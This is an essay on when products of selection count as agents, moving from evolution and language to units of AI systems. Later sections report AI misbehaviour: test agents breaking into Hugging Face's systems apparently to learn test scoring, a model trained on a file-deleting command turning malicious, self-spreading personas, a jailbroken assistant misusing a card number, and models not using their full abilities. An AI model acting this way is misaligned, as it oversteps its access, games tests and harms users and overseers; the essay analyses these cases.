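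Selection can build complicated things because it keeps each improvement while others arise. Suppose an eye needs 20 parts, and each attempt at a part has a one in ten chance of getting it right. Getting all 20 right at once would take about 100 billion billion attempts. If each part is useful as soon as it appears, and selection keeps it, about 200 attempts are enough. But unlike an engineer, selection can't keep a useless part for later use.

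Selection doesn't aim at what is good for the population either. Suppose an animal that shares food loses 1 unit and the others gain 4 units between them. If every animal shares, each gains 3 units overall. An animal that stops sharing saves 1 unit and still gets food from the others, so selection favours it, until no animal shares and none gains anything. In a similar example from Gardner, selection favours the fittest individuals at every step, but average fitness falls. Okasha (2022) explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that we can deny that evolution has a goal and still accept that the organisms it produces behave in goal-directed ways.

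Being copied, belonging to a population that adapts, and adapting oneself are different things. If a poster stops attracting customers, photocopies of it won't do any better. If a hospital starts using a new antibiotic, a few bacteria may already be resistant, and their descendants will take over. The population has then adapted, although no individual bacterium has. Without the resistant bacteria, the whole population would have died. A burglar who finds the door locked and tries a window has adapted within minutes, without reproducing.

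### Language as a guest of the brain

Young children learn most of their native language with little formal teaching. The linguist Noam Chomsky explained this by proposing that people are born with a universal grammar, a set of principles that all human languages follow. In *Language as shaped by the brain*, Christiansen and Chater (2008) ask instead why languages are so easy for brains to learn.

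They argue that our genes couldn't have evolved to encode arbitrary rules of grammar, because languages change much faster than genes do. Human populations also spread out and lost contact, so each would have adapted to its own local language. Expecting them to evolve the same arbitrary rules would be like expecting engineers in separate laboratories to choose the same settings for their modems.

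On Christiansen and Chater's account, languages instead came to suit brains that already existed, because people were more likely to learn and keep using the forms they found easy. English speakers, for example, tend to put long phrases after short ones, as in "she left on the table the letter that had worried her all week". Japanese speakers tend to put long phrases first. Both habits reduce the load on memory, given each language's sentence structure.

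Christiansen and Chater, following Darwin, describe languages as organisms that evolved in symbiosis with people, which they consider a useful metaphor. Terrence Deacon had argued in *The Symbolic Species* (1997) that languages evolve to suit the children who must learn them. The linguist George van Driem takes the metaphor more literally and describes language as a symbiont that lives in human brains.

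*Language as ergonomic perfection* (2008) objects that the metaphor adds nothing to decades of work on how general and specifically linguistic abilities interact, and that it has no clear basis in biology. *Memes shape brains shape memes* (2008) argues instead that the comparison is literal, because a language is a vast complex of memes, which are ideas, words or habits that people copy from one another. On this view, organisms and languages are both collections of copied things that do better together than apart.

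Even if the second view is right, it doesn't make a language an agent. A tapeworm and a virus both depend on a host, but a tapeworm can move and respond to its surroundings, while a virus outside a cell does almost nothing. A language is more like the virus, because it does nothing when nobody is using it. The comparison is still useful if it leads us to ask what has to happen for a word or rule to pass from one person to the next.

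### An alien language and ten learners

In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2008), Kirby, Cornish and Smith studied this by having people learn an "alien" language. It had words for 27 pictures, each showing a square, circle or triangle that was black, blue or red and moved horizontally, bounced or spiralled. A computer made up the first set of words by joining two to four syllables at random, so similar pictures didn't have similar words.

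The first learner studied 14 of the pictures with their words. After three rounds of training, the learner gave a word for all 27 pictures, including the 13 not used in training. These answers became the language for the next learner, who studied a new random selection of 14. There were four chains of ten learners each. Nobody told the learners that their answers would go to someone else. They thought they were copying the aliens' language as well as they could, and many didn't notice that the test included new pictures.

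Kirby and colleagues measured error by counting the letter insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn a learner's word into the previous learner's word, adjusted for length. Scores range from 0 for identical words to 1 for completely different ones. For example, "tupin" and "tupim" differ in one letter out of five, so they score 0.2. The average error fell by 0.75 between the start and end of the chains. Some later learners reproduced the whole language perfectly, although they had seen only about half of it.

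The languages had become easier partly because they had lost most of their words. In one chain, "tuge" came to mean anything that moved horizontally. By the sixth learner, "poi" covered most spiralling objects, but blue triangles and squares that spiralled were "tupin" and red ones were "tupim". The next learner kept only two of these exceptions, and the one after that kept none. The language now had five words: "tuge", "poi" and one for each shape of bouncing object. The last two learners passed it on unchanged.

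A language with five words for 27 pictures is easy to learn but not very informative. In a second experiment, Kirby and colleagues therefore changed the training so that if a word stood for several pictures, the next learner saw it with only one of them, chosen at random. The learners didn't know this and had the same task as before. The table shows how many different words were left in each chain.

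| Chain | Start | After 1 learner | After 3 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, first | 27 | 17 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Unfiltered, second | 27 | 17 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Unfiltered, third | 27 | 24 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Unfiltered, fourth | 27 | 23 | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Filtered, first | 27 | 23 | 17 | 21 | 16 |
| Filtered, second | 27 | 26 | 10 | 16 | 12 |
| Filtered, third | 27 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 12 |
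| Filtered, fourth | 27 | 19 | 17 | 17 | 23 |

Error still fell in the filtered chains, by 0.43 on average, but for a different reason. In one of them, words came to have three parts, for colour, shape and movement. The one exception was "renana", for a red circle that bounced. A learner of a fully regular language of this kind needs to remember only nine parts to name all 27 pictures. The chance that a random set of 14 pictures leaves out any of the nine is less than 1 in 700.

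### Why the languages became easier

We can explain this without supposing that the languages were trying to survive. Suppose a word has no connection with the words for similar pictures, so that nobody could guess it. It can reach the next learner only if its picture is among the 14 in the training set. Even if every learner had a perfect memory, the chance of its surviving all ten would be:

*(14/27)¹⁰ = 0.0014, or about 1 in 700*

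A word that follows a pattern can survive even when its picture isn't in the training set, because a learner who has noticed the pattern can work out the word. People also tend to give similar pictures similar words when they forget or have to guess, which creates new patterns. Patterned words therefore accumulate and arbitrary ones disappear. Filtering out ambiguous words stops learners from picking up the pattern of using one word for many pictures, but they can still learn to build words from parts.

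Kirby and colleagues describe the languages as evolving to maximise their own transmissibility. This is a fair summary, but the languages never competed with one another, because each learner produced exactly one language for the next. Words and patterns competed within each language. The languages also could not prepare for a change. If someone had suddenly applied the filter to the language with only two words, the next learner would have seen just two pictures and had to guess the rest.

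The learners in the original experiment already spoke at least one language and might have imposed its structure on the alien one, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the two experiments produced different kinds of structure from similar groups of students. Learners also don't need to think they are learning a language. Cornish, Dale and colleagues (2017), in *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning*, asked people only to remember sequences and passed their answers on to others. The sequences developed statistical patterns like those of language.

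Outside the laboratory, people also use language to communicate, which gives them a reason to keep useful distinctions. According to *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty*, we should expect words and constructions to spread if they are easy to learn, easy to produce or useful for communication. English can therefore become easier to learn without doing anything to make that happen. To predict the next change, it helps to know what learners hear, forget and need to say.

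### When a product of selection is like an agent

Many organisms are products of selection that we can usefully describe as agents, so we need a way to tell them apart from languages. In his 2018 book on agency in evolution, Okasha argues that an agent needs unity of purpose, according to the summary in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. We can treat a fox as if it were trying to survive and reproduce because its eyes, legs and stomach all contribute to the same end. If its legs served one end and its stomach another, we couldn't predict what the fox would do by asking what it was trying to do. Organisms usually have this unity, while genes and groups have it less often.

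Groups can lack unity even when selection favours some groups over others. Suppose one group has eight animals that share food and two that don't, while another has two that share and eight that don't. In the first group, each sharer leaves 2 offspring and each of the others leaves 4. In the second, the numbers are 1 and 2. The first group does better, with 24 offspring against 18. But only 43 per cent of the offspring are sharers, compared with 50 per cent of the parents, because sharers leave half as many offspring as the others in their group. Price's equation separates the two effects:

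*total change = selection between groups + average selection within groups*

*−7.1 = 4.3 − 11.4 (percentage points)*

*Capturing the superorganism* (Gardner and Grafen, 2009) therefore distinguishes group selection from group adaptation. Selection between groups raised the number of sharers, but we would have predicted the wrong result if we had treated each group as an agent trying to have as many offspring as possible.

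They test when this treatment is justified by comparing it with the mathematics of selection. For example, no new gene should be able to spread if every group is already doing as well as it can, but at least one should be able to if all the groups are doing equally badly. There are six such correspondences, and all hold when the members of each group are genetically identical. One such group is the Portuguese man-of-war, which looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of small, cloned animals.

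Four of the six hold when members differ genetically but all have the same expected number of offspring. The other two fail because an improvement might need a particular mixture of members that never ends up in the same group. If members can compete to leave more offspring than one another, none of the six is guaranteed to hold. Gardner and Grafen require the effects of competition to be negligible in practice, not completely absent, since the theory of individual organisms also relies on idealised assumptions.

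A later paper, *Group adaptation, formal darwinism and contextual analysis*, distinguishes two ways of understanding the correspondences, which differ on when groups count as adaptive units. Twyman and Gardner (2026), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, extend the original model to insect colonies with a queen and sterile workers. All six correspondences hold if only one queen reproduces, whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both control what the colony does. When the workers' genes have some control, selection can act on them only if the queen is related to the workers, because only she can pass those genes on.

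If a colony has several queens, or its workers lay eggs, all six correspondences fail. Few known species have a single queen who does all the reproducing, so this is a serious restriction. Even sterile workers can have interests that conflict with the queen's. In ants whose queen has mated once, workers share three quarters of their genes with their sisters but only a quarter with their brothers, while the queen is equally related to her sons and daughters. The workers therefore benefit from raising more females than would be best for the queen. Twyman and Gardner's model leaves out sex differences, so it doesn't cover this conflict.

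### A language, a meme and an ant colony

The table applies both criteria to an ant colony with one queen and sterile workers, to a language, and to a simple meme such as a tune. Gardner and Grafen's mathematics is about genes, so it applies to languages and memes only by analogy.

| | Language | Simple meme | Ant colony |
|---|---|---|---|
| How new ones arise | People learn it and change it | People copy it | Young queens start new colonies |
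| Do its parts serve one purpose? | Often not | It has few parts that could conflict | Mostly |
| Do its parts compete to leave more copies? | Yes | Hardly | No |
| Can it respond to a new obstacle? | Only if speakers do | Only if people change it | Yes, through its workers |

Words can spread without the rest of their language. English speakers adopted "tycoon" without adopting Japanese grammar, and "sofa" can partly replace "couch" even if the number of English speakers stays the same. Speakers and listeners may also want different things from a language. Mumbling, for example, saves the speaker effort but makes the listener work harder. A language is therefore more like a group whose members compete and move between groups than like a colony of clones.

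A tune has hardly any internal conflict, but that isn't enough to make it an agent. Unity of purpose is only one condition for treating something as an agent, and even a stone has no internal conflict. A tune can't notice that people have stopped singing it and try a different rhythm. It still makes sense to ask which features helped a tune spread, just as we can ask how a gene affects its chances of being copied. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* describes a similar distinction in biology between units of selection, such as genes, and units of adaptation, such as whole organisms.

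The ant colony is the best candidate of the three. *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms* quotes the biologist William Morton Wheeler, who wrote that a colony has no detectable purpose except to keep itself going until it can produce other colonies. If a flood blocks the way to food, we can predict that the workers will find another route, even if we don't know which ant will find it. But describing the colony as an agent is useful only where the ants' interests agree. To predict the ratio of males to females a colony raises, we need to know whether the queen or the workers have more control.

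### What reproduction explains

An agent doesn't need to reproduce. A mule is usually sterile, but it looks for water when it is thirsty and will walk round a fence to reach it. A robot that finds its charger from anywhere in a building can also have a goal, even if nobody builds another like it.

The mule exists only because its ancestors reproduced, and the robot exists only because people did. But this explains only where their goals came from. We can predict the mule's route to water without knowing anything about its ancestors.

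Reproduction isn't enough for agency either. A fragment of a sugar crystal dropped into a strong sugar solution can start a new crystal with the same structure, but neither crystal pursues a goal. Chain letters are a harder case because they can also evolve. People make small changes when they copy them, later copies keep the changes, and a letter that threatens bad luck may be copied more often than one that doesn't. After many rounds, the surviving letters could look as if a skilled manipulator had written them. But if everyone starts throwing them away, the letters can't change their threats in response, so someone has to write a new one.

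Reproduction is still important because it can explain why an organism has goal-like traits at all, and why those traits sometimes cause harm. Okasha gives the example of freshwater plankton that move up and down during the day in response to light. Their goal seems to be a certain level of light, which they maintain despite disturbances. The behaviour probably evolved because it helped them avoid predators, not because the level of light mattered in itself. Even in a tank with no predators, the plankton should respond to a lamp overhead.

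A history of selection can therefore suggest which goals to look for, but we have to disturb the organism to find out which ones it has. The history can also suggest where pursuing those goals will no longer benefit the organism. If a lamp attracted plankton towards a predator, they would still be pursuing the target they inherited, but without the benefit that led selection to favour it.

### Testing for an egregore

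The word "egregore" comes from occultism, where it means a being that a group's shared thoughts create or sustain. Some people now use it for ideologies, online movements and other shared ideas that seem to have a will of their own. The blogger apriiori writes in *quotient agents ii* that the word has no sharp agreed definition but has something to do with treating groups of memes or other social patterns as agents.

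apriiori also suggests why such beings can seem more real than they are. People may be able to keep track of only about 150 relationships, but they hear about far more people than that. They may cope by treating a whole group as a single character, who then seems to contradict himself whenever two of its members disagree. apriiori doesn't defend the figure of 150, and the explanation doesn't depend on it. It also allows that large groups sometimes do act together.

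Suppose thousands of people in 50 towns oppose a new airport and have no central organisation. The police ban their marches, and within a month most of the towns' campaigners are sending complaints to the airport's investors instead. Perhaps campaigners in each town tried something different, the complaints in one town frightened an investor, and the others copied them. In that case a population of tactics has adapted, as the bacteria did. Or perhaps a few well-known campaigners suggested the complaints and everyone else followed. An observer can't tell from the overall pattern whether the movement itself found a way round the ban, because, as Language Log's *Agentic culture* notes, simple agents can produce complex patterns without being aware of them.

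If the investors stopped replying, an observer who treated the movement as an agent should predict that it would find another way to oppose the airport, and roughly how soon. Another observer could predict what would happen from what individual campaigners want, whom they copy and what they have already tried. The agent description would have stronger support if the first observer's predictions were consistently better, especially after the original campaigners had left. It would gain more support if information from one town reliably changed what people did in other towns in ways that helped to stop the airport, even when those changes didn't gain them followers or status.

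Evidence of unchecked competition within the movement would count against describing it as an agent. Suppose the most extreme campaigners attract the most followers, but their behaviour increases public support for the airport. If extreme tactics keep spreading anyway, we can predict the movement better from what attracts followers than from what would stop the airport. The same comparison would help us assess claims about AI characters that spread from one user to another.

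## Which part of an AI system is the agent

Before we can ask whether an AI character is trying to spread, we have to separate the character from everything else that people call "the AI". Suppose a customer asks Robin, a travel company's booking assistant, to get a refund for a cancelled flight. At least five systems here could be the agent.

The weights are the billions of numbers that training produced, and many other companies may use the same ones. A run is the model's work on a single conversation. Robin is the character that the run presents. The assembled system is the model together with tools, such as email and a ticketing database, and stored notes about each customer. A group is several assembled systems that exchange messages, such as the travel company's and the airline's.

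| | Persistence | Memory | Actuators | Goals | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Until someone deletes the last copy | What training left behind, and nothing new in use | None | No single goal, but tendencies that recur in many runs | People make exact copies |
| Run | Until the conversation ends | The conversation so far | The text it produces | Mostly set by the conversation | People can restart it from the same text |
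| Character | As long as something keeps recreating it | Whatever the run or the notes supply | The text of the run that presents it | Fairly stable values and habits | People can paste its description into a new chat |
| Assembled system | As long as someone keeps it going, even with a new model | Notes and files that outlast each run | Its tools | Tasks that can continue from one run to the next | People can set up another |
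| Group | While members come and go | Shared messages and files | Its members' tools | Depends on how its members work together | New members can form new groups |

Whether a claim about "the AI" is true often depends on what the term refers to. "It remembers me" may be true of the assembled system but false of the weights. "It wants to help" may be true of the character Robin but false of another character that the same weights can produce.

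### Fixed weights and changing behaviour

Companies usually freeze a model's weights before releasing it, so using the model doesn't change them. The frozen weights amount to one enormous rule, which gives the probability of each possible next step after any text:

*P(action | situation, context)*

The context is everything the model receives as input, including its instructions and the conversation so far. If we hold the context fixed, we get a policy for that run. A different context gives a different policy, even with the same weights.

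Suppose button A in the ticketing tool issues a refund and button B closes the request without one. A run with these instructions presses A 95 per cent of the time when a customer is owed money. If we add a notice that an update has swapped the buttons, the run presses B 95 per cent of the time. Under the causal definition, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The run meets this definition, but the weights alone do not. This also settles the earlier question about frozen programs that can adapt, because the notice changes the run's policy while the weights apply the same rule to one more input.

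Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, call this contextual adaptation and distinguish it from adaptation that changes a system's parameters, as when a robotic gripper updates its settings after dropping things. They treat agency as a matter of degree, depending on how a system chooses actions, represents their outcomes and adapts. They rate language models low on representing outcomes, because they think the models only associate prompts with replies and don't represent what an action would cause. This rating is a judgement based on other research, and the buttons could be one way to check it. A run that reads the notice and presses the right button the first time has had no mistake to learn from, so it must have used the information about what the buttons do.

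The adaptation is also fragile. If nobody posts the notice, the run has to detect the change by checking whether the money arrived. That information is lost when the conversation ends, so the next customer's run will press the wrong button again.

### Where a run begins and ends

A run is not a particular machine, since one conversation may need several processors at once, its successive replies may come from data centres in different cities, and each processor may be working on other people's conversations too. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, use these facts to argue against identifying an AI mind with a piece of hardware. They ask which entity would have mental states if a language model has any. Our question is only which unit helps us predict what happens, but much of their evidence bears on it.

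The philosopher Jonathan Birch argued in 2025 that nothing persists through a conversation except the transcript, so the companion that users seem to be talking to is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this overlooks most of what connects one step to the next. As a model processes each token, which is a word or part of a word, it stores some of its intermediate results and consults them when processing later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on the previous 100 through 8 channels in each of 80 layers:

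*8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 connections*

Each connection carries 128 numbers, and some of what the connections carry looks like a plan. In an experiment by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, the model Claude was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" to rhyme with. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Activity that stood for "rabbit" was present before the model began the second line, and it influenced the words that led up to the rhyme.

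If the company's servers move this conversation to another machine after the words "His hunger", the new machine usually recalculates the intermediate results from the transcript. With the same weights, it gets almost exactly the same results, including the plan to end the line on "rabbit". If the company has switched to a different model, the results differ, and the line might end with "habit" instead.

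Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, says that we talk to a thread of conversational memory, which can continue when the model changes. Beckmann and Butlin think that a change of model replaces one participant with another. Part of each view is useful for prediction. If a customer's conversation moves to a cheaper model halfway through, the new model should still have the customer's flight number, because it is in the transcript, but it may not follow a plan that the first model never wrote down.

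### Whether models use the abilities they have

A run may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't try very hard. Measures of goal-directedness that look only at success confuse the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's result with the result that its own abilities should allow:

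*goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)*

Suppose the task is to build a tall tower from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 centimetres, and one model would average 18 if it made full use of its abilities. If it averages 17, its score is 2/3, because it gains two of the three centimetres it could have gained over random choice. Another model also averages 17, but it is so bad at measuring that it could not do better, so its score is 1.

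To estimate what each model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues tested the parts of each task separately. In the tower task, blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and the model can measure any block any number of times. The readings are noisy, with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height, so averaging several gives a better estimate. The researchers first asked each model only to find the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

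Two runs of Gemini 1.5 Pro show the difference between ability and effort. In one, its first two readings of one block were 9.68 and 7.08 centimetres. It measured the two most promising blocks four times each and built the tallest possible tower. In the other, on a longer task, it measured each block once. It wrote that it should probably take more measurements but went ahead without them, and the result was worse than it could have been.

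In one of the three other tasks, the model knew the blocks' heights and had to divide all the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Three blocks can be divided into two towers in 3 ways, and five blocks in 15. In another task, the model also had to build the towers by giving commands. A fifth of its commands went wrong at random, and a fifth of the replies contained a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined measuring, planning and building.

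Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building the towers they were told to build, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan the towers, so they scored lower on goal-directedness.

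Longer conversations didn't fully explain the shortfall, since the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers took them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its abilities allowed.

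The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a property of the model and not just of the task. In our terms, the goal of building a tower belonged to the run, because it came from the instructions. The tendency to work hard or cut corners recurred across runs, so it came from the weights.

A system with a low score may still have goals, though. If developers trained a model to keep its answers short, it may stop measuring early for that reason, even if the tower is worse as a result. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only how far models pursued the goals in their instructions. Their method also assumes that a small task requires less drive than a large one. They left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the environment's replies. Developers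 have also released many more capable models since, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, though the method still applies to them.

### Looking inside a run

A run can also fail because its internal picture of its surroundings is wrong. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* looks for such a picture inside GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The model had to reach a goal square in grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. It chose an optimal move 97 per cent of the time in the smallest grids and 79 per cent in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

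When the model needed a key to open a door on its way, it always got the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that training had taught the model to associate keys with progress in games. This is another tendency in the weights that conflicts with the goal of the run.

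The researchers then trained a small network, called a probe, to read the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. The maps were rough, with about 70 per cent of squares correct and the goal usually within two squares of its true position, but they helped to explain the model's mistakes. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong for the real grid were right for the map the probe had read.

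This helps with mistaken agents, such as the mouse that searches an empty corner for cheese. A false belief that a probe reads from a system's activity is much less arbitrary than one an observer invents to fit its behaviour. Some of the 58 per cent will still be coincidences, since there are only four possible moves and often more than one is good.

Another probe predicted the model's upcoming moves from its activity. The probe predicted the next move correctly 66 per cent of the time from activity after the model had finished reasoning. It predicted the next five moves correctly 7 per cent of the time from activity before the reasoning began, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. The run therefore contained some information about its moves several steps ahead.

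We don't yet know whether the model uses this information in the form that the probes read. The researchers replaced some of its internal activity with activity from a grid in which they had moved the goal or the model's position. The model's choices changed only when they did this in every layer at once. Replacing a single layer's activity at the places where the probes had read the maps had no effect. In an earlier experiment in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, a classifier could distinguish models trained to predict one token in a passage from models trained to predict all of them, even on new material. But this identifies how a model was trained, not what the model is trying to do in a particular run.

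### Characters

The same weights can produce a helpful assistant, a ghost or a pirate, but some characters are stable enough to help predict the system's behaviour. Beckmann and Butlin reserve the word "persona" for characters with a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits that we can recognise again.

Lu and colleagues had three models answer questions in 275 roles, from analyst to demon. They averaged each model's internal activity in each role and looked for the main ways in which these averages differed. Out of several thousand possible directions, 4 accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in one model, 8 in another and 19 in the third. In all three, the most important direction ran from roles like the usual assistant, such as teacher and librarian, to strange ones, such as ghost and demon.

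Characters can also explain why training on one narrow task sometimes changes a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. Researchers trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files. When they asked whom it would invite to dinner, it named Hitler, although the training had included nothing about dinner guests. The best explanation is that the training moved the model towards a malicious character it could already present. In related experiments, adding activity in the direction for this character produced similar behaviour, and subtracting it suppressed that behaviour.

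Preferences also seem to depend on the character. Gilg and colleagues found a direction that indicates how much a model prefers a task. For the usual assistant, the value along this direction was high for creative writing and low for writing a fraudulent email. When the model presented an evil character, the value was high for the fraudulent email. The question of what the weights prefer may have no useful answer unless it specifies the character.

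If a user tricks Robin into behaving like a villain halfway through a conversation, predictions based on Robin's values will fail. But the villain can still use the card number the customer gave Robin, because the run hasn't ended. We should therefore look at the run to predict what a system knows, though we often need to look at the character to predict what it will do with that knowledge.

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) goes further and argues that characters plausibly have minds of their own, located in the conversation and not in the model. It compares a chat with a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. We can predict much of the game from what the queen and the bard want. But the queen doesn't count as a further mind, because we can predict the game better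 from what Roberta and Callum want. For example, Roberta will stop playing the queen as ruthless if Callum gets upset.

Keeling and Street think a chat is different because no simpler account in terms of the user and the model predicts it as well. They present this as plausible, not proven, since it depends on Dennett's view that successful prediction is enough for having a mind. We can use their comparison without deciding whether that view is right. If "Robin wants to please the customer" predicts the replies better than what we know about the run and its instructions, then the character is a useful unit. If Robin stops acting this way whenever the instructions change, we should focus more on the instructions.

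### Characters that users passed on

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), a post by Adele Lopez on the forum LessWrong, describes characters that seemed to spread between chats. Many cases involved GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Users came to believe that a particular character had awakened in their conversations, and some began posting on its behalf. Some shared prompts, which Lopez calls seeds, meant to bring out a similar character in other people's chats. Others saved text to restore their own character in a new chat.

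The evidence comes mainly from what people chose to publish, especially on Reddit. It doesn't show how many people tried a seed and got nothing unusual, or how often users had already asked for a mystical character. We often can't tell which parts of a post the user wrote. Nobody assigned some users to receive seeds and others ordinary prompts. The evidence therefore shows that something like this happened, but not how common it was or what caused it.

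The characters could resemble one another without having spread by copying, because two people who had never seen a seed could get similar characters from the same weights. To test whether one character derives from another, we could change an arbitrary detail in a seed, such as a name or a favourite symbol, and see whether it turns up in later chats.

Even if the characters do derive from one another, they needn't be trying to spread. Users will share the prompts that produce the most compelling characters, and others will disappear. A chain letter can come to look manipulative through the same kind of selection. Unlike a chain letter, a character may also adapt within a conversation. If a user says that they are tired of posting, the run can reply with a new argument for continuing, though that argument reaches other chats only if somebody copies it or a memory feature stores it.

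To separate these possibilities, researchers could tell the character that the user's forum has banned such posts, without mentioning any alternative. If the character often suggested another way to reach new users, and ordinary characters on the same weights didn't, that would be some evidence that it has a goal of spreading. If it carried on with the conversation, the users' wishes and the model's habits would be enough to explain what Lopez found. But if the seed included a request to share the character, the goal would have come from whoever wrote the seed.

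### Tools and stored memory

Suppose the airline needs three days to answer Robin's refund request. The run ends when the customer closes the chat, but the assembled system stores a note to follow up with the airline on Thursday. On Thursday, a program starts a new run, which reads the note and sends an email. No single run lasts three days, the weights contain nothing about the refund, and the character isn't present between runs. The assembled system is therefore the right unit for predicting Thursday's email.

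We can confirm this by changing one part at a time. If we delete the note, nobody chases the airline, even though the model is unchanged. If we keep the note but replace the model with another company's, the email will probably still go out. For this task, the goal persists in the notes, much as an ant colony's route persists in its scent trail. The parts also work together in a way that Bitcoin and its miners do not. The planning serves the goal in the notes, gets information from the tools and can direct what they do.

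Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, similarly distinguishes a model that turns prompts into replies from an agent that puts the model in a continuing loop with goals and memory. He contrasts such agents with programs that carry out a policy somebody wrote in advance, such as software that monitors a set of computers and applies a known sequence of repairs when something differs from the specification. In his account, an agent works out a course of action after it receives the goal. He acknowledges that the model inside is a fixed function and that the agent's tools and permissions limit what it can do.

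A script that sent the same email every Thursday would also follow up with the airline, and we could predict every email from its timetable. Describing the assembled system as an agent becomes more useful when something goes wrong. If the airline's email address no longer works, the system may find a complaints form on the airline's website, though nobody programmed it to. The travel company can't prepare for this by reading a timetable, so it has to consider which tools the system has and what else it could do with them.

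### About 1,200 agents, or one group

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In an investigation published in August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages and about 700 that joined the attack. We can describe the attack as something one group did or something about 700 agents did.

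Miehling and colleagues argue that a system of interacting agents can have abilities, and even a kind of collective agency, that its members lack. But having a new ability doesn't mean the system has a goal. A firm can be a useful unit because it keeps to its recorded decisions when its members disagree, and we would need something comparable in a system of agents to treat it as a unit too.

We can't tell from the numbers alone whether the group was an agent. About 500 of the agents that exchanged messages didn't join the attack, so "the group attacked" is a poor guide to what any one of them did. But the group could still have been an agent, just as a firm can pursue a project that many of its employees never work on. The fact that so many agents did the same thing is also weak evidence that they acted as a group, because if they had the same weights and similar instructions, they might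 have acted alike without influencing one another.

METR concluded that the main aim seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring worked. A single agent taking a test could have that aim, so this doesn't favour treating the group as the agent either.

Repeating the situation in a closed simulation would tell us more. If each of 1,200 agents decided independently, with a 58 per cent chance of joining, the number that joined would vary only slightly between repetitions. The standard deviation would be:

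*√(1,200 × 0.58 × 0.42) ≈ 17*

The total would therefore usually fall within about 35 of 700. If it swung between almost none and almost all, the agents would be influencing one another, or something would be influencing all of them. Blocking the messages in half the repetitions would help show which.

Influence among members alone wouldn't make the group an agent, because panic also spreads from person to person in a crowd. Stronger evidence would be that members took on different jobs for a shared result, gave up chances to do well individually, and replaced one another when some of them stopped. We could then predict the group's next step from what remained to be done, without knowing which member would take it.

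Whether the individual agent or the group is the better unit depends on the question. To estimate how many agents will join in next time, we should study the individual agents and what they are responding to. Anyone who has to contain such an incident should plan for the group, even if it has no goal of its own, because shutting down one agent leaves the others running, with the messages still available to them.

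### Who is responsible

All five candidates are things that people built, released or switched on. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, argue that talk of increasingly "agentic" AI can help companies and developers avoid blame by directing it at their models. They see agency as something people attribute to one another and to things, not as a property that a system has more or less of. The attribution can change with the observer and the legal setting. We should therefore study when people start treating an AI system as an agent and who benefits when they do.

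Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, objects more directly to calling AI systems agents. He says that their purposes come from outside and their designers' decisions determine their behaviour, so calling them agents diverts attention from the organisations that build, buy and use them. He takes agency to include having intentions of one's own, making conscious decisions and being ultimately responsible.

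These are good reasons to be cautious about the word "agent". A company could easily take credit for Robin as its own product when bookings go well, then blame it as an autonomous agent when refunds go missing.

But when we describe a system as an agent, as we have used the phrase, we are only saying how to predict it, not that it is conscious or that anyone should blame it. Rehak includes responsibility in his definition, so part of the disagreement is about words. It is also partly about facts, because he says that AI systems have no internal representation of their situation. The rough maps in GPT-OSS-20B count against that, even though we don't know exactly how the model uses them. Timaite and Castelle are right that observers can disagree about whether to call something an agent, but those observers can still agree on how many measurements a model took before it built its tower.

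Predicting a system and deciding who is responsible for it require different information. To predict whether Robin will issue a refund, we need to know its instructions, notes and tools. To decide who should answer for a wrong refund, we need to know who gave it access to payments, what they knew about the risks, whether they could have prevented the mistake, and who gained from taking the chance. We may predict the refund best by treating the assembled system as the agent, while the responsible party is the travel company, the developer of the model or both.

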